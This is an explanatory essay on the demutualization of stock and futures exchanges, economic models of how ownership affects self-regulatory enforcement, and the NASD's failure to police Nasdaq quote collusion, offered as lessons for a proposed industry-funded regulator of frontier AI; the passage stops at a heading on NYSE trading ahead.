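# Exchange Demutualization and Its Lessons for Industry Self-Regulation of Frontier AI

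## How exchanges came to regulate themselves, and why they became companies

Demutualization is the conversion of a stock or futures exchange from an association owned by the brokers and dealers who trade on it into a company owned by shareholders. Before 1993, every major stock exchange was owned by its members. By 2006, the main exchanges of Sweden, Australia, Britain, Canada, Hong Kong and the United States had converted. Lawyers and economists took an interest because exchanges also write rules for the firms that trade on them and punish those that break the rules. In the United States, exchanges kept that duty after their owners changed.

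### The exchange as a club

Stock exchanges were started by their own customers, traders who wanted a dependable place to deal. In 1792, New York brokers signed the Buttonwood Agreement, which bound them to prefer one another when buying and selling. The exchange that grew out of it adopted a constitution in 1817 and detailed by-laws in 1820. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, outlines this history in its discussion paper *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004).

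In a mutual exchange, the brokers and dealers who trade on the exchange also own and govern it, usually without aiming at a profit. *Stock Exchanges at the Crossroads* (Fleckner, 2006) describes the members as customers, owners and managers at once. Any profit would have come mainly from fees the members themselves paid, so they had little reason to seek it. When technology cut the exchange's costs, fees fell. After the Australian exchange demutualized, its head said that some services, especially those for stockbrokers, had been "substantially underpriced" under the old regime.

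Each member of an exchange owned a seat, and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had 1,366 of them. A seat gave its owner the right to trade, for customers or on the member's own account, as well as a vote in the exchange's affairs and a share in any surplus. A non-profit exchange could not pay dividends, so members received the surplus through lower access fees and trading profits (Karmel 2002, *Turning Seats into Shares*). Members could also sell their seats, at prices that reflected what buyers expected to earn by trading there. The last recorded price of an NYSE seat, at the end of 2005, was $3.55 million.

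*Electronic Exchanges Are Inevitable and Beneficial*, a 1999 article by Pirrong, explains traders' ownership of their exchanges as a way to prevent extortion between traders and the owner of the trading floor. A floor trader's skill in reading the flow of orders, and a reputation among other traders for standing by a price, were worth little anywhere else. The trading floor was just as specialized. The Chicago Board of Trade had one as large as a hangar for a Boeing 747, with 27,000 miles of wiring. An outside owner could have demanded a large part of the traders' earnings as the price of admission, or threatened them with harmful rules, while the traders could have threatened to leave the owner with an empty hall.

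The non-profit form resolved a different conflict, among the members. Higher fees hurt some kinds of traders more than others. If the exchange had paid out its profits in equal shares, the members least affected by fees would have gained by raising them at the others' expense. Pirrong similarly treats the slow, political governance of exchanges as a drawback of protecting each group of members from the others.

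### The rules and the 1934 settlement

Members governed one another, and the companies whose shares they traded, through four main kinds of rule. Trade practice rules cover how brokers and dealers handle customers' orders. The standard example is the ban on trading ahead, in which a broker who has a customer's large buy order buys for the firm's own account first and profits when the customer's order pushes up the price. Listing rules set the conditions a company must meet to list its shares and keep them listed, such as regular disclosure and the make-up of its board; the NYSE had some by the mid-nineteenth century. Market integrity rules forbid manipulation and insider trading, and the exchange monitors orders and trades for breaches, which is called market surveillance. Financial soundness rules require member firms to stay solvent enough to meet their obligations. Exchange staff inspect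 members' premises and read their financial reports, and penalties range from fines to permanent expulsion.

Until 1934, US exchanges regulated themselves with almost no public oversight. The crash of 1929 weakened political support for this arrangement. A 1933 House report estimated that half of the securities issued in the period it covered, $25 billion worth, had proved worthless. The Pecora hearings in Congress then exposed the NYSE's failures to investigate manipulation, and an April 1934 Senate report, cited in an SEC staff memorandum, discussed the "inadequacy" of the exchanges' self-regulation.

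Congress nevertheless left the policing with the exchanges. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and required exchanges to register with it and act as self-regulatory organizations. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, here under the supervision of a government agency that can approve, change or override its rules and decisions. According to the Cato Institute (2026), SROs can investigate members, rule on violations, impose fines and shut firms out of the market. The legal scholar Jennings observes that exchanges had governed the admission and conduct of members long before 1934, and that the Act built on this by giving them the first responsibility for policing.

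Congress chose self-regulation partly because it thought direct federal regulation of the industry's inner workings too expensive and inefficient. Trading practices were also complicated, which favoured rule-writers who knew them first-hand. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, the framers of the Act also reasoned that an SRO could punish conduct that was unethical but not illegal. Fleckner adds less flattering reasons, including tradition, objections from market participants and doubts about whether government could do the job, and cites another scholar's verdict that self-regulation was the "result of historical accident and political expediency". These explanations are compatible, but if the industry's resistance helped to produce the arrangement, its adoption in 1934 is weak evidence that it was the best one available.

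The 1934 delegation did not cover dealers who traded outside the exchanges. They had a voluntary association, but only about 1,700 of the country's 6,000 securities dealers joined it, and the SEC concluded that it was not regulating the market effectively. Leading investment bankers came to agree with the SEC that such a body needed legal status. The Maloney Act of 1938 provided for this, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the forerunner of today's Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), registered under it. The congressional reports on the bill warned that the alternative was more SEC branch offices, more public spending and "minute, detailed, and rigid regulation of business conduct by law". In 1975 Congress gave the SEC considerably more power over the exchanges and required them to put rule changes out for public comment, but it kept the division of labour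 between the agency and the self-regulators.

### Why members gave up ownership

By the 1990s a computer could do the trading floor's central job. Traders entered orders at terminals, and the computer matched them by price and time of arrival. This removed the conditions that, in Pirrong's account, had favored member ownership. Floor brokers were no longer needed, anyone with a screen could see prices that only people on the floor had known before, and dealers who could easily switch markets had little to fear from an owner who tried to overcharge them. Trade could also move quickly. LIFFE, London's futures exchange, lost its biggest contract, on German government bonds, to the computerized exchange Eurex, and went electronic after what Pirrong calls a "near-death experience".

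In the United States, regulation helped the newcomers. The SEC's 1997 order-handling rules opened up price information and let electronic communications networks, which are for-profit systems that match buyers and sellers by computer, compete for trades in Nasdaq stocks. Regulation ATS, adopted in 1998, gave the networks formal standing. According to the SEC Historical Society, Nasdaq had lost a third of its trades to them before it introduced a more ambitious system in 2001. By September 2004, according to the SEC, the American Stock Exchange handled only about 21 percent of the volume in the stocks it listed, while the NYSE still had roughly 80 percent. But lost volume cannot be the whole explanation for why exchanges converted, because in early 2006 the NYSE was completing its conversion and the American Stock Exchange had not converted.

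Members had also stopped wanting the same things. Floor brokers opposed systems that would make them obsolete, while big brokerages pressed the NYSE to automate. A narrower gap between buying and selling prices would draw investors to an exchange but cut its dealers' income. Any significant change had to pass through committees or a member vote, and the chairman of the Pacific Exchange complained in 1999 that the wait for approval "can seem interminable". The Chicago Board Options Exchange tried to pay for new technology by selling more memberships, but the existing members rejected the proposal.

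Exchange managers tended to say in public that they were converting to raise money. A non-profit association cannot sell shares to outsiders, and trading systems are expensive; the NYSE, the Pacific Exchange, London and Nasdaq all cited their need for capital. Fleckner doubts that this mattered as much as they implied, because listed exchanges had only rarely raised money after converting and many had hoarded the cash. He considers the shift of decisions from brokers to senior management at least as important as the new capital. Managers had reason to emphasize capital instead, because members had to vote for conversion and were unlikely to support it if told that its purpose was to take away their power. Fleckner also mentions managers' hopes of better pay and members' wish for shares they could easily sell, but does not think that either drove the worldwide trend.

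### The sequence of conversions

Stockholm was the first exchange to demutualize, in 1993. The Australian Stock Exchange converted and listed its shares in 1998. London's conversion date is less certain. Fleckner gives 1999, but Pirrong, writing that year, counted London among the exchanges still considering the change. London listed its shares in 2001. Toronto and Hong Kong both converted in 2000. Of the Chicago futures exchanges, the Board of Trade was still considering conversion in 1999, but the directors of the Mercantile Exchange had already voted for a for-profit company with publicly traded stock. By May 2005 the Mercantile Exchange's holding company was listed on two stock markets. Nasdaq, a subsidiary of the NASD, converted and listed its shares in 2002.

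The NYSE took two attempts to convert. In 1999 its chairman, Richard Grasso, told a Senate committee that conversion was "critically needed", but the plan soon failed, partly over tax and partly because the members resisted more than expected. By 2005 electronic trading had been a threat for years, and the biggest change since 1999 was that the members were less able to refuse. Investigators had pursued the exchange and its specialist firms, the dealers at the centre of its floor auction, for securities fraud. Grasso, who had long protected the specialists, had lost his post, and in January 2005 a seat sold for as little as $975,000. That April the NYSE announced a merger with Archipelago, an electronic exchange whose parent company already had listed shares. The members approved the merger in December, and the combined company listed in 2006, with 70 percent of its shares set aside for the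 former seatholders.

### Conversion, listing and the duty to regulate

Accounts of demutualization often treat three steps as one, though they can happen years apart or not at all. Conversion changes who owns the exchange, listing puts its shares on a public market, and self-listing puts them on the exchange's own market. In a 2003 survey that Fleckner reports, 42 of 85 exchanges had converted, but only 18 of those had listed. Tokyo became a company in 2001, Philadelphia in 2004 and the Chicago Stock Exchange in 2005, and none had listed by early 2006.

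Removing an exchange's regulatory duties is a further decision, and under US law it did not follow from the other two. The 1934 Act allows only registered brokers and dealers to be members of an exchange, which gives them the right to trade there, but it does not expressly require them to own the exchange. The SEC had at times written as though the Act required a "traditional membership structure", but in December 1998 it said that, under certain conditions, it did not object to for-profit exchanges. The duty to regulate came with registration as an exchange, whoever held the shares. When the SEC approved several exchanges' conversions in the early 2000s, it accepted them as for-profit SROs, with a cap on the stake any one member could control so that large brokers could not use their shares to sway the regulatory staff.

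In Germany, regulatory duties were separate from the listed company from the start. Deutsche Börse, listed since 2001, operates the Frankfurt Stock Exchange, but the regulatory powers belong to the exchange itself, which is a public agency under German law. Investors could therefore buy shares in the operator without acquiring an interest in regulation, so long as the two bodies stayed separate in practice. In the United States, that separation was still disputed when the NYSE first proposed to demutualize. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, indicated that he would object if a listed NYSE tried to run its regulatory arm directly.

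In July, Claims Journal (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator for advanced AI models that would report to the SEC and resemble FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of US brokerage firms. Days earlier, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan, which the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI praised. A draft executive order circulated inside the administration, but the effort lost momentum, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) supports the idea but objects that the proposals have said little about the institutional details its success would depend on. Those details include board seats, funding and the supervisor's powers, and securities exchanges have already tried several versions of each.

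## How ownership changes the incentive to police members

A for-profit exchange that keeps its regulatory duties has to pay investigators with money that could otherwise go to its shareholders. Many officials expected this to weaken enforcement. In 2004 the SEC warned that exchanges owned by shareholders "may commit insufficient funds to regulatory operations". A year later, the International Monetary Fund cautioned that an exchange managed mainly for profit "may have less interest in devoting resources to its regulatory functions" (*Special Topics in Securities Market Development and Regulation*, in the handbook *Financial Sector Assessment*).

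Elliott's IMF working paper *Demutualization of Securities Exchanges* (2002) distinguishes two dangers. Shareholders might underfund regulation, and the exchange might hesitate to discipline firms whose trades bring it revenue. Elliott accepts that in theory an exchange should only gain from adequate standards, but thinks it might still give in to competitive pressure.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency for the futures markets, heard the same worries in a review of self-regulation that began in 2003. The CFTC's *Conflicts of Interest in Self-Regulation and Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2006) records that some participants feared listed exchanges would save on regulatory staff and technology to satisfy shareholders and analysts in the short term. Christopher Hehmeyer, co-chairman of the firm Goldenberg Hehmeyer, told a hearing that the exchanges had been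 doing very well but that "a couple of bad quarters" could expose hidden conflicts. The Chicago and New York Mercantile Exchanges argued that the changes would strengthen self-regulation. Exchanges told the agency that their competitive advantage lay in fair, fraud-free markets, and that public listing gave them owners with a long-term interest in good regulation.

An article from the Cato Institute argues similarly, in economic terms, that exchanges "live or die with trading volume" and so have every reason to protect the investors who supply it. Brokers who own an exchange also earn their money from trading, so this argument supports some enforcement under any owner. It does not establish whether shareholders would enforce more or less than brokers.

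In *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges* (2008), Reiffen and Robe compare for-profit and mutual exchanges using what they describe as the first formal model of the subject. They find that, in many circumstances, a for-profit exchange has more reason than a mutual exchange to enforce trade practice rules, such as the ban on trading ahead. Regulators had feared the opposite. Both economists worked at the CFTC but wrote in a personal capacity, and a journal published a later version of the paper in 2011.

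### The players and the hidden price

The model has three parties: a customer, a broker and an exchange. The customer hires the broker to make a trade, such as selling a share. The sale brings either a good price, w2, with probability q2, or a poor price, w1, with probability q1. Only the broker sees which price the market offered. A dishonest broker who sold at w2 can therefore report w1 and keep the difference.

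Real violations are usually less crude, but Reiffen and Robe argue that they share this element. For example, a broker who trades ahead of a customer's order gives the customer a worse price than the best one available, and the customer cannot tell.

The exchange first announces its fee per trade, the share of reports it will inspect and the fine for lying. The customer then chooses a broker and offers terms that set how much the broker must hand over after a good trade and after a poor one. Because many brokers compete for the order, the customer can set any terms under which the broker does not expect to lose money. The broker trades, sees the true price, reports a price and hands over the money. Finally, the exchange inspects some of the reports. Each inspection costs c and always uncovers the truth, and a broker caught lying pays the fine to the injured customer.

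The exchange cannot fine a broker more than the broker has, which is the gain from the lie, w2 − w1, plus the broker's own wealth, A. It also has to keep its customers, who will trade elsewhere unless they expect to receive at least U after paying the fee. Because U is higher than w1, customers will leave if every broker reports the poor price.

Both kinds of exchange inspect only reports of poor prices, since no broker gains by reporting a poor price as a good one. Both also set the largest fine a broker can pay, because a larger fine deters misreporting just as well with fewer inspections.

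The central calculation is the one facing a broker who has just sold at the good price. If nobody checks, a lie brings in w2 − w1. If the exchange inspects the report, which happens with probability p, the broker loses that gain and A as well. On average the lie is worth

(w2 − w1) − p(w2 − w1 + A)

and a customer who wants the truth must let an honest broker keep at least this much of a good price. Inspections make lying less attractive, and so they reduce the reward that customers have to offer for honesty. Reiffen and Robe call the reward a carrot and the inspections a stick.

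### Whose income the exchange serves

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, had earlier modelled a self-regulator that acts for its members, and Reiffen and Robe adopted this as their description of a mutual exchange. It maximizes the brokers' income and charges a fee that just covers the cost of inspections. The brokers' income consists of the rewards they receive for honesty, and every additional inspection shrinks those rewards. The mutual exchange therefore inspects only as often as it must to stop customers from leaving. The share of low reports it inspects is

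(U − w1) / (q2(w2 − w1 + A) − q1c)

The numerator is the customer's shortfall if the exchange never inspected. Brokers would always report the poor price, so the customer would receive w1 instead of the U available elsewhere. The denominator measures how quickly inspections make up this shortfall. More inspections raise what customers receive from good trades, which come with probability q2. They also raise the fee, because the exchange must pay to inspect low reports, which honest brokers make with probability q1.

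This policy leads to the main finding of DeMarzo and colleagues, that a self-regulator acting for its members investigates less often than customers would choose. Brokers compete hard for each order and on their own could not keep much of the price. Joint control of the body that decides how often to investigate gives them, in the paper's words, "substantial market power", even without an agreement on commissions.

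A for-profit exchange maximizes its fees minus the cost of inspections. The brokers' rewards no longer go to its owners, and money that customers pay to brokers is money the exchange could have charged in fees. So it keeps inspecting more until the reward for honesty has fallen to zero, which happens when it inspects this share of low reports:

(w2 − w1) / (w2 − w1 + A)

This rate equals the gain from a successful lie divided by everything a broker loses if the exchange discovers it. At this rate, a broker gains nothing on average by lying, so customers no longer have to pay brokers extra to tell the truth. The exchange then raises its fee until customers receive only U, the minimum needed to keep them.

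### A worked example

Suppose a share sells for $105 with probability 0.4 and for $95 with probability 0.6, for an average of $99. The broker has $5, an inspection costs $1, and the customer could get $97 elsewhere.

The mutual exchange inspects about 37 percent of low reports. At that rate, a broker who lies about a good trade gains $4.44 on average, so the customer lets the broker keep $4.44 of each good price. The broker earns an average of $1.78 across good and poor trades. The customer also pays a fee of 22 cents per trade to cover inspections and ends up with $97.

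The for-profit exchange inspects 10/15, or about 67 percent. The broker now hands over the full $105 after a good trade and earns only enough to cover the costs of trading. The exchange charges a fee of $2, spends 40 cents of it on inspections and keeps $1.60 for its shareholders. The customer again receives $97.

The for-profit exchange inspects more because, in this setting, it earns more from inspections than they cost. Raising the inspection rate by one percentage point costs it 0.6 cents per trade but increases what customers receive from their brokers by an average of 6 cents, all of which the exchange can add to its fee. For the mutual exchange, those 6 cents come from its own members.

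The gap depends on what customers could get elsewhere. The table varies U and keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Customer's alternative (U) | Mutual exchange's inspection rate | For-profit exchange's inspection rate | Members' income per trade (mutual) | Shareholders' profit per trade (for-profit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $96.00 | 19% | 67% | $2.89 | $2.60 |
| $97.00 | 37% | 67% | $1.78 | $1.60 |
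| $98.00 | 56% | 67% | $0.67 | $0.60 |
| $98.60 | 67% | 67% | $0 | $0 |

As customers' alternative improves, the mutual exchange has to inspect more to keep them, while the for-profit exchange cuts its fee and keeps its inspection rate the same. The two rates meet at $98.60, where the for-profit exchange's profit reaches zero. Reiffen and Robe's assumption about gains from trade would end the example slightly earlier, at $98.40. Ownership matters most in the top row, where customers have poor alternatives and the mutual exchange can be lax without losing them.

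At every value of U in the table, customers do equally well under both kinds of owner. If they chose the inspection rate themselves and paid only its cost, they would choose 67 percent, as the for-profit exchange does, and keep $98.60. But the exchange charges them for the whole benefit. Conversion therefore moves income from brokers to shareholders through stricter policing.

The for-profit exchange's formula does not include the cost of an inspection. In the example with U at $97, the exchange would not inspect any less until inspections cost $5 each and used up the entire fee, contrary to the intuition that a profit-seeking owner cuts whatever is expensive. The exchange would still prefer cheaper inspections. If new technology halved their cost to 50 cents, the for-profit exchange would gain 20 cents per trade and the members of the mutual exchange about 12 cents, so shareholders would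 pay more for the technology than members would.

Both kinds of exchange inspect less when brokers are richer, because a rich broker has more to lose. If the broker in the example has $15 instead of $5, the inspection rates fall to about 21 percent and 40 percent. A broker with no wealth can lose only the gain from the lie, so the for-profit exchange would have to inspect every low report. Reiffen and Robe add that A can also stand for the future earnings a broker would lose through suspension. Brokers earn less on a for-profit exchange, so they lose less if suspended, and the exchange has to inspect even more often.

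### When some brokers have less to lose

No broker in the basic model ever cheats, because each exchange makes honesty worthwhile. But US futures exchanges had several hundred trade practice cases in the decade before the paper. To allow for cheating, Reiffen and Robe gave brokers different amounts of wealth, which customers cannot see before choosing a broker.

Suppose half the brokers in the example have $15 and the other half still have $5. The richer brokers can pay a fine of up to $25, but the poorer ones can pay only $15. If the mutual exchange sets the fine at $15 for everyone, it can keep all of them honest by inspecting 37 percent of low reports, as before.

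If the exchange raises the fine to $25, it can cut inspections to about 28 percent. The richer brokers stay honest. The poorer ones cannot pay more than $15, and with fewer inspections they do better by lying about every good trade. Their average income rises from $1.78 to $2.33 per trade, while that of the richer brokers falls to $1.22, because customers, who offer everyone the same terms, now demand more after a good trade. Customers still receive $97 on average, but how much each one gets depends on whether they happen to get an honest broker, which is what trade practice rules are meant to prevent.

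Members of a mutual exchange would therefore disagree about its policy. The poorer brokers would want the large fine and few inspections, which sounds strict but would let them cheat, while the richer brokers would want the smaller fine and more inspections. A for-profit exchange would side with the richer brokers on the fine, because it makes $1.60 per trade by deterring everyone and only 88 cents by tolerating some cheating. It would still inspect 67 percent of low reports.

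In this example, the disagreement persists as long as richer brokers make up between about 9 and 91 percent of the total. Above that range, even the for-profit exchange would set the large fine and tolerate the few who cheat. Reiffen and Robe prove more generally that a for-profit exchange prevents all cheating whenever a mutual exchange does, but a mutual exchange does not always prevent all cheating when a for-profit one does. The difference comes entirely from mutual exchanges that act for their poorer members. A mutual exchange run for its richer members would tolerate cheating in the same cases as a for-profit exchange, although it would always inspect less.

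### What customers can see

The result depends on customers knowing how often the exchange inspects. Fines are usually public, but Reiffen and Robe concede that customers may not be able to observe the true chance of detection. An exchange could promise a certain inspection rate, wait until customers had settled their terms with brokers, and then inspect less often.

They argue that this temptation is stronger for a mutual exchange. In the example, a for-profit exchange would save 40 cents per trade by secretly stopping inspections. The members of a mutual exchange would gain about $2.22 per trade from lying, before counting any savings on inspections.

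Still, 40 cents would raise the for-profit exchange's profit by a quarter, so it too has a reason to cheat on its promise. Reiffen and Robe expect concern for its reputation to restrain it, since customers can read the enforcement budget in a listed company's annual report. That gives some protection, but a budget reveals little about how many suspicious trades the staff examined or how carefully. Reiffen and Robe also note that a mutual exchange's fees only cover its costs, so its members may get no direct benefit from a smaller budget, whereas shareholders do, and they suggest that regulators may have had this difference in mind. The model therefore doesn't rule out the hidden cuts that regulators feared, but it shows that brokers who own an exchange also have a strong motive to make them.

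The exchange must also punish the violations it finds. The economist Silvester van Koten notes that in other theoretical models, self-regulators have an incentive to cover up violations. An exchange might well do so if it would lose more customers from a public scandal than from the cheating itself. Neither formula accounts for this.

### Who can leave, and who sets the fee

In the model, the customer decides where to trade and the broker accepts the terms on offer, but on the stock exchanges of the early 2000s, brokers often decided where orders went. The SEC worried that exchange staff would go easy on large firms that could send their trades to another market. A single member paid about 47 percent of the National Stock Exchange's transaction charges in 2003. On the NYSE, the number of specialist firms fell from 27 in 1999 to 7 in 2002, and one of them accounted for more than 28 percent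 of trading volume in 2003.

In Reiffen and Robe's model, shareholders police brokers more strictly than members do, but the difference shrinks as the amount brokers could earn elsewhere rises. Reiffen and Robe include a term for this amount but set it to zero. If brokers in the example could earn 80 cents per trade on another exchange, the for-profit exchange would have to let them earn that much, and its inspection rate would fall from 67 to 53 percent. If they could earn $1.78, which is what the mutual exchange gave them, the rate would fall to 37 percent and the exchange would make no profit.

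The exchange must also be able to charge for honest dealing. In the example, the for-profit exchange charges $2 and the mutual exchange charges 22 cents. If the for-profit exchange's fee were capped at $1, it could not collect the full benefit of strict enforcement and would inspect only 50 percent of low reports. If the fee were capped at 22 cents, it would inspect 37 percent, the same as the mutual exchange. In either case it would not inspect less, because customers who knew the inspection rate would leave.

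Per-trade fees match the practice of the large US futures exchanges, which Reiffen and Robe had in mind. Stock exchanges also earned money from listing fees and from selling market data, and the SEC reported in 2004 that competition had pushed down the fees that trading markets charged. Lower fees do not necessarily weaken enforcement. If fees fall because customers have better alternatives, the mutual exchange has to inspect more, as in the lower rows of the table. If they fall for some other reason, the for-profit exchange inspects less. In both cases, the for-profit exchange's lead in inspections over the mutual exchange narrows.

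### Other ways to keep brokers honest

In the basic model, an honest broker never hands over more than the trade brought in. Reiffen and Robe also considered brokers who can guarantee the customer a minimum payment out of their own wealth and absorb the loss on a poor trade. The for-profit exchange still inspects more. With $1 of wealth per broker and the other numbers unchanged, the inspection rates are about 29 percent at the mutual exchange and 75 percent at the for-profit one. With $3, the rates fall to zero at the mutual exchange and 25 percent at the for-profit one.

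With the original $5, however, neither exchange would inspect anything. The broker could promise the customer $99 whatever the actual price, and would then have nothing to lie about. So the gap in the main example, 37 percent against 67, depends on brokers being unable to offer such guarantees. The paper considers this realistic, since brokers do not generally pay customers more than they received.

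Reputation can also partly substitute for inspections. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) studies customers who can rely on either. It finds that the threat of investigation by a self-regulator can make brokers better off and customers worse off, because that threat displaces reputational penalties that would have served customers better. The result concerns a self-regulator that the brokers set up themselves, but it is still a reason not to treat a high inspection rate as proof that customers are well protected.

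### The rules the model leaves out

This kind of argument suits trade practice rules because the exchange keeps the benefit of enforcing them, since the customers who receive honest prices also pay its fees. As Reiffen and Robe acknowledge, enforcing other rules, such as the ban on manipulation, can also benefit rival exchanges that do not help fund the enforcement.

The paper limits its conclusion to what its model covers, which excludes listing rules, bans on insider trading and price manipulation, and the rules that keep member firms solvent. These omissions are tolerable for US futures exchanges. Trade practice violations produced most of their enforcement cases in the decade before the paper, the government usually handled manipulation cases, and they had no equivalent of the stock exchanges' listing rules. The model covers less of a stock exchange's job, and it does not address the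 danger that an exchange will admit weak companies to earn their listing fees.

One of the SEC's worries was that a for-profit exchange might use discipline to raise revenue from firms that ran competing trading systems. Some futures industry participants told the CFTC that exchanges might regulate their competitors too harshly. The model also leaves out both abuses, because in it every fine goes to the injured customer and no broker competes with the exchange. An exchange that inspected more often after converting might be protecting its customers or harassing its rivals.

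The model also does not explain why exchanges converted. In the table, a mutual exchange earns more for its members than a for-profit exchange earns for its shareholders, until both earn nothing. Members would not give up ownership to get stricter enforcement, and Reiffen and Robe assume that other gains, such as a better response to changes in the market, outweighed this loss.

They did not test their prediction against records, but they proposed that researchers check whether enforcement budgets, staff numbers and the frequency of investigations rose after conversion, allowing for better surveillance technology and changes in competition. The number of penalties would be a poor substitute because, in the basic example, both exchanges would record no violations even though one inspects nearly twice as often as the other.

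## Failures of supervision under member ownership

Some officials feared that for-profit exchanges, answering to shareholders, would enforce rules less strictly than member-owned ones, whose own record was poor. The SEC censured the Philadelphia and Boston stock exchanges in 1980, and the Chicago Board Options Exchange in 1989, for failing to police their members. Larger failures followed at the country's two biggest stock markets, Nasdaq in the early 1990s and the NYSE from about 1999.

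### The missing odd eighths

The NASD, an association of brokers and dealers, owned and regulated Nasdaq. Dealers called market makers quoted a bid, at which they would buy a stock, and a higher ask, at which they would sell it. The gap between the market's highest bid and lowest ask, called the inside spread, was a cost to investors. Market makers usually filled small customers' orders at these best prices even when a competitor was quoting them, so each dealer gained when the others kept the inside spread wide. The average stock had eleven market makers, and regulators had relied on competition among them to keep spreads narrow.

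Dealers quoted most stocks in steps of one-eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) compared 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks with 100 from the NYSE and the American Stock Exchange, which Eisenbeiss (2002) describes as similar in price and market value. For 70 of the Nasdaq stocks, including Apple Computer, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth such as $20 1/8 or $20 3/8. When every quote falls on a quarter, the inside spread cannot be less than 25 cents. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, and Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were implicitly colluding.

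Newspapers reported the study in May 1994, and the SEC opened a formal inquiry that autumn. Its staff reviewed thousands of hours of taped telephone calls and questioned traders. The SEC's report on the NASD and Nasdaq (1996) described the quoting convention that traders had followed. Dealers whose own bid and ask in a stock were at least 75 cents apart moved their quotes only in quarters of a dollar, while those with a smaller gap could use every eighth. Before May 1994, more than 80 percent of the domestic stocks on Nasdaq's main list fit this pattern.

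Traders who broke the convention received calls from people complaining, and some dealers refused to trade with them. According to the Department of Justice, a caller might say, "You're spoiling it for everybody." The department brought an antitrust case against 24 firms in July 1996, although it found no evidence of an express agreement among all the market makers.

Economists disagreed about whether the dealers had succeeded in raising prices. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of academics, doubted that so many dealers could sustain collusion. Michael Barclay, an expert witness for investors suing the dealers, found that spreads on even-eighth stocks fell sharply when the stocks moved to the NYSE or the American Stock Exchange, while spreads on other stocks did not. In *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, Benston (2007) re-examined the question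 using 1,044 such moves and attributed Barclay's result to a few thinly traded stocks with spreads of $1.50 or more. The NASD had hired Benston in 1995 to review Christie and Schultz's work but did not fund this paper, which the *Journal of Financial Economics* rejected.

Benston points out that market makers had to honour their quotes for at least 1,000 shares, which exposed them to better-informed traders. That could justify a wide spread, but it does not explain the missing odd eighths as well. On Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public could not see, the same dealers quoted the same stocks in odd and even eighths almost equally often. Quotes there did not narrow the Nasdaq spread, so they did not reduce what dealers earned from the public. Benston also accepts that some market makers probably tried to fix prices. The NASD had evidence of these attempts and did not investigate,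 so the case against it does not depend on how far they succeeded.

### Who knew at the NASD, and who could act

In June 1990, the NASD's Trading Committee discussed the convention with the association's legal and market surveillance staff present. One member called it an "ethic", and two others said that anyone who narrowed a spread could expect phone calls. The committee decided that the convention was an internal matter for a traders' trade association to address.

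Two years later, a senior NASD executive described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure in a memo to top management, and recommended protecting dealers who competed on price. Management did not open an investigation. When *Forbes* reported on the complaining calls in 1993, the same executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true." After Christie and Schultz's findings became public, the NASD denied the problem and paid for research to discredit the findings.

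The staff could not bring a disciplinary case without permission from a committee of members, either a district committee or the Market Surveillance Committee. The SEC called this a "grand jury" function. The district committees also judged contested cases and approved settlements. Representatives of market-making firms held most of the seats on the main disciplinary committees, and the by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on the board. A case against the convention might therefore have needed approval from a dealer who had taken part in it.

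These dealers did want enforcement against firms that made heavy use of the Small Order Execution System, which automatically filled small orders at the market makers' quoted prices. The NASD set up a dedicated telephone line for complaints about these firms and subjected some of them to special inspections. In 1994 the firms filed several thousand complaints that market makers had refused to honour their quotes, and an NASD committee excluded most of the complaints on grounds that contradicted the rules. The NASD brought six formal cases for such refusals from 1991 to 1994 against members that also belonged to the NYSE, which included the largest firms. It brought 13 such cases against this group in 1995, while the SEC was investigating.

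The NASD also had a commercial reason to want narrower spreads, because it feared losing listings to the NYSE. At a meeting in May 1994, one of its executives urged market makers to narrow them. But the NASD treated spreads as a matter of competition between markets, not as possible misconduct by its members. One of its remedies, the excess spread rule, may have made things worse by giving dealers another reason to object when one of them narrowed a spread. The rule limited each dealer's spread to 125 percent of the average of the three narrowest in the stock, so one dealer's narrower spread could force others to narrow theirs.

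The SEC had the power to step in throughout, and conceded in its report that it shared responsibility for preventing such conduct.

### The fourteen undertakings of 1996

In August 1996, the SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the main findings. The SEC (1996) imposed no fine, citing the NASD's commitment to spend an additional $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. Its order also required the NASD to carry out fourteen undertakings, grouped here by the problem they addressed.

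| Problem | What the NASD undertook to do |
|---|---|
| Dealers controlled boards and committees | Give public and non-industry members at least half the seats on its board, on the boards of its regulatory subsidiaries and on six committees; give a subsidiary, NASD Regulation, day-to-day charge of supervision; let staff alone decide whom to investigate, prosecute and admit |
| Dealers judged and admitted their competitors | Appoint experienced lawyers to preside over disciplinary hearings; apply uniform standards for membership and access |
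| The NASD did not check its own work | Set up an independent internal audit staff; hire an outside consultant to report on these reforms for three years |
| Surveillance was weak | Build a record of each order from receipt to execution; improve inspection of how firms handle orders; enforce prompt and accurate trade reports |
| Dealers refused to honour quotes | Deal with complaints during the trading day, so that a valid complaint could still lead to a trade |
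| Dealers coordinated prices and punished competitors | State in its rules that coordination and retaliation are unlawful; act against pricing conventions, harassment and refusals to deal; rewrite or repeal the excess spread rule |

The board requirement, which FINRA asked in 2026 to loosen, built on changes that had already begun. In 1995, a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman had recommended separating regulation from the running of Nasdaq. Members kept part of their old role, because industry representatives still formed the majority of each disciplinary panel. The largest change was that member committees lost their veto over starting a case.

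### Trading ahead at the New York Stock Exchange

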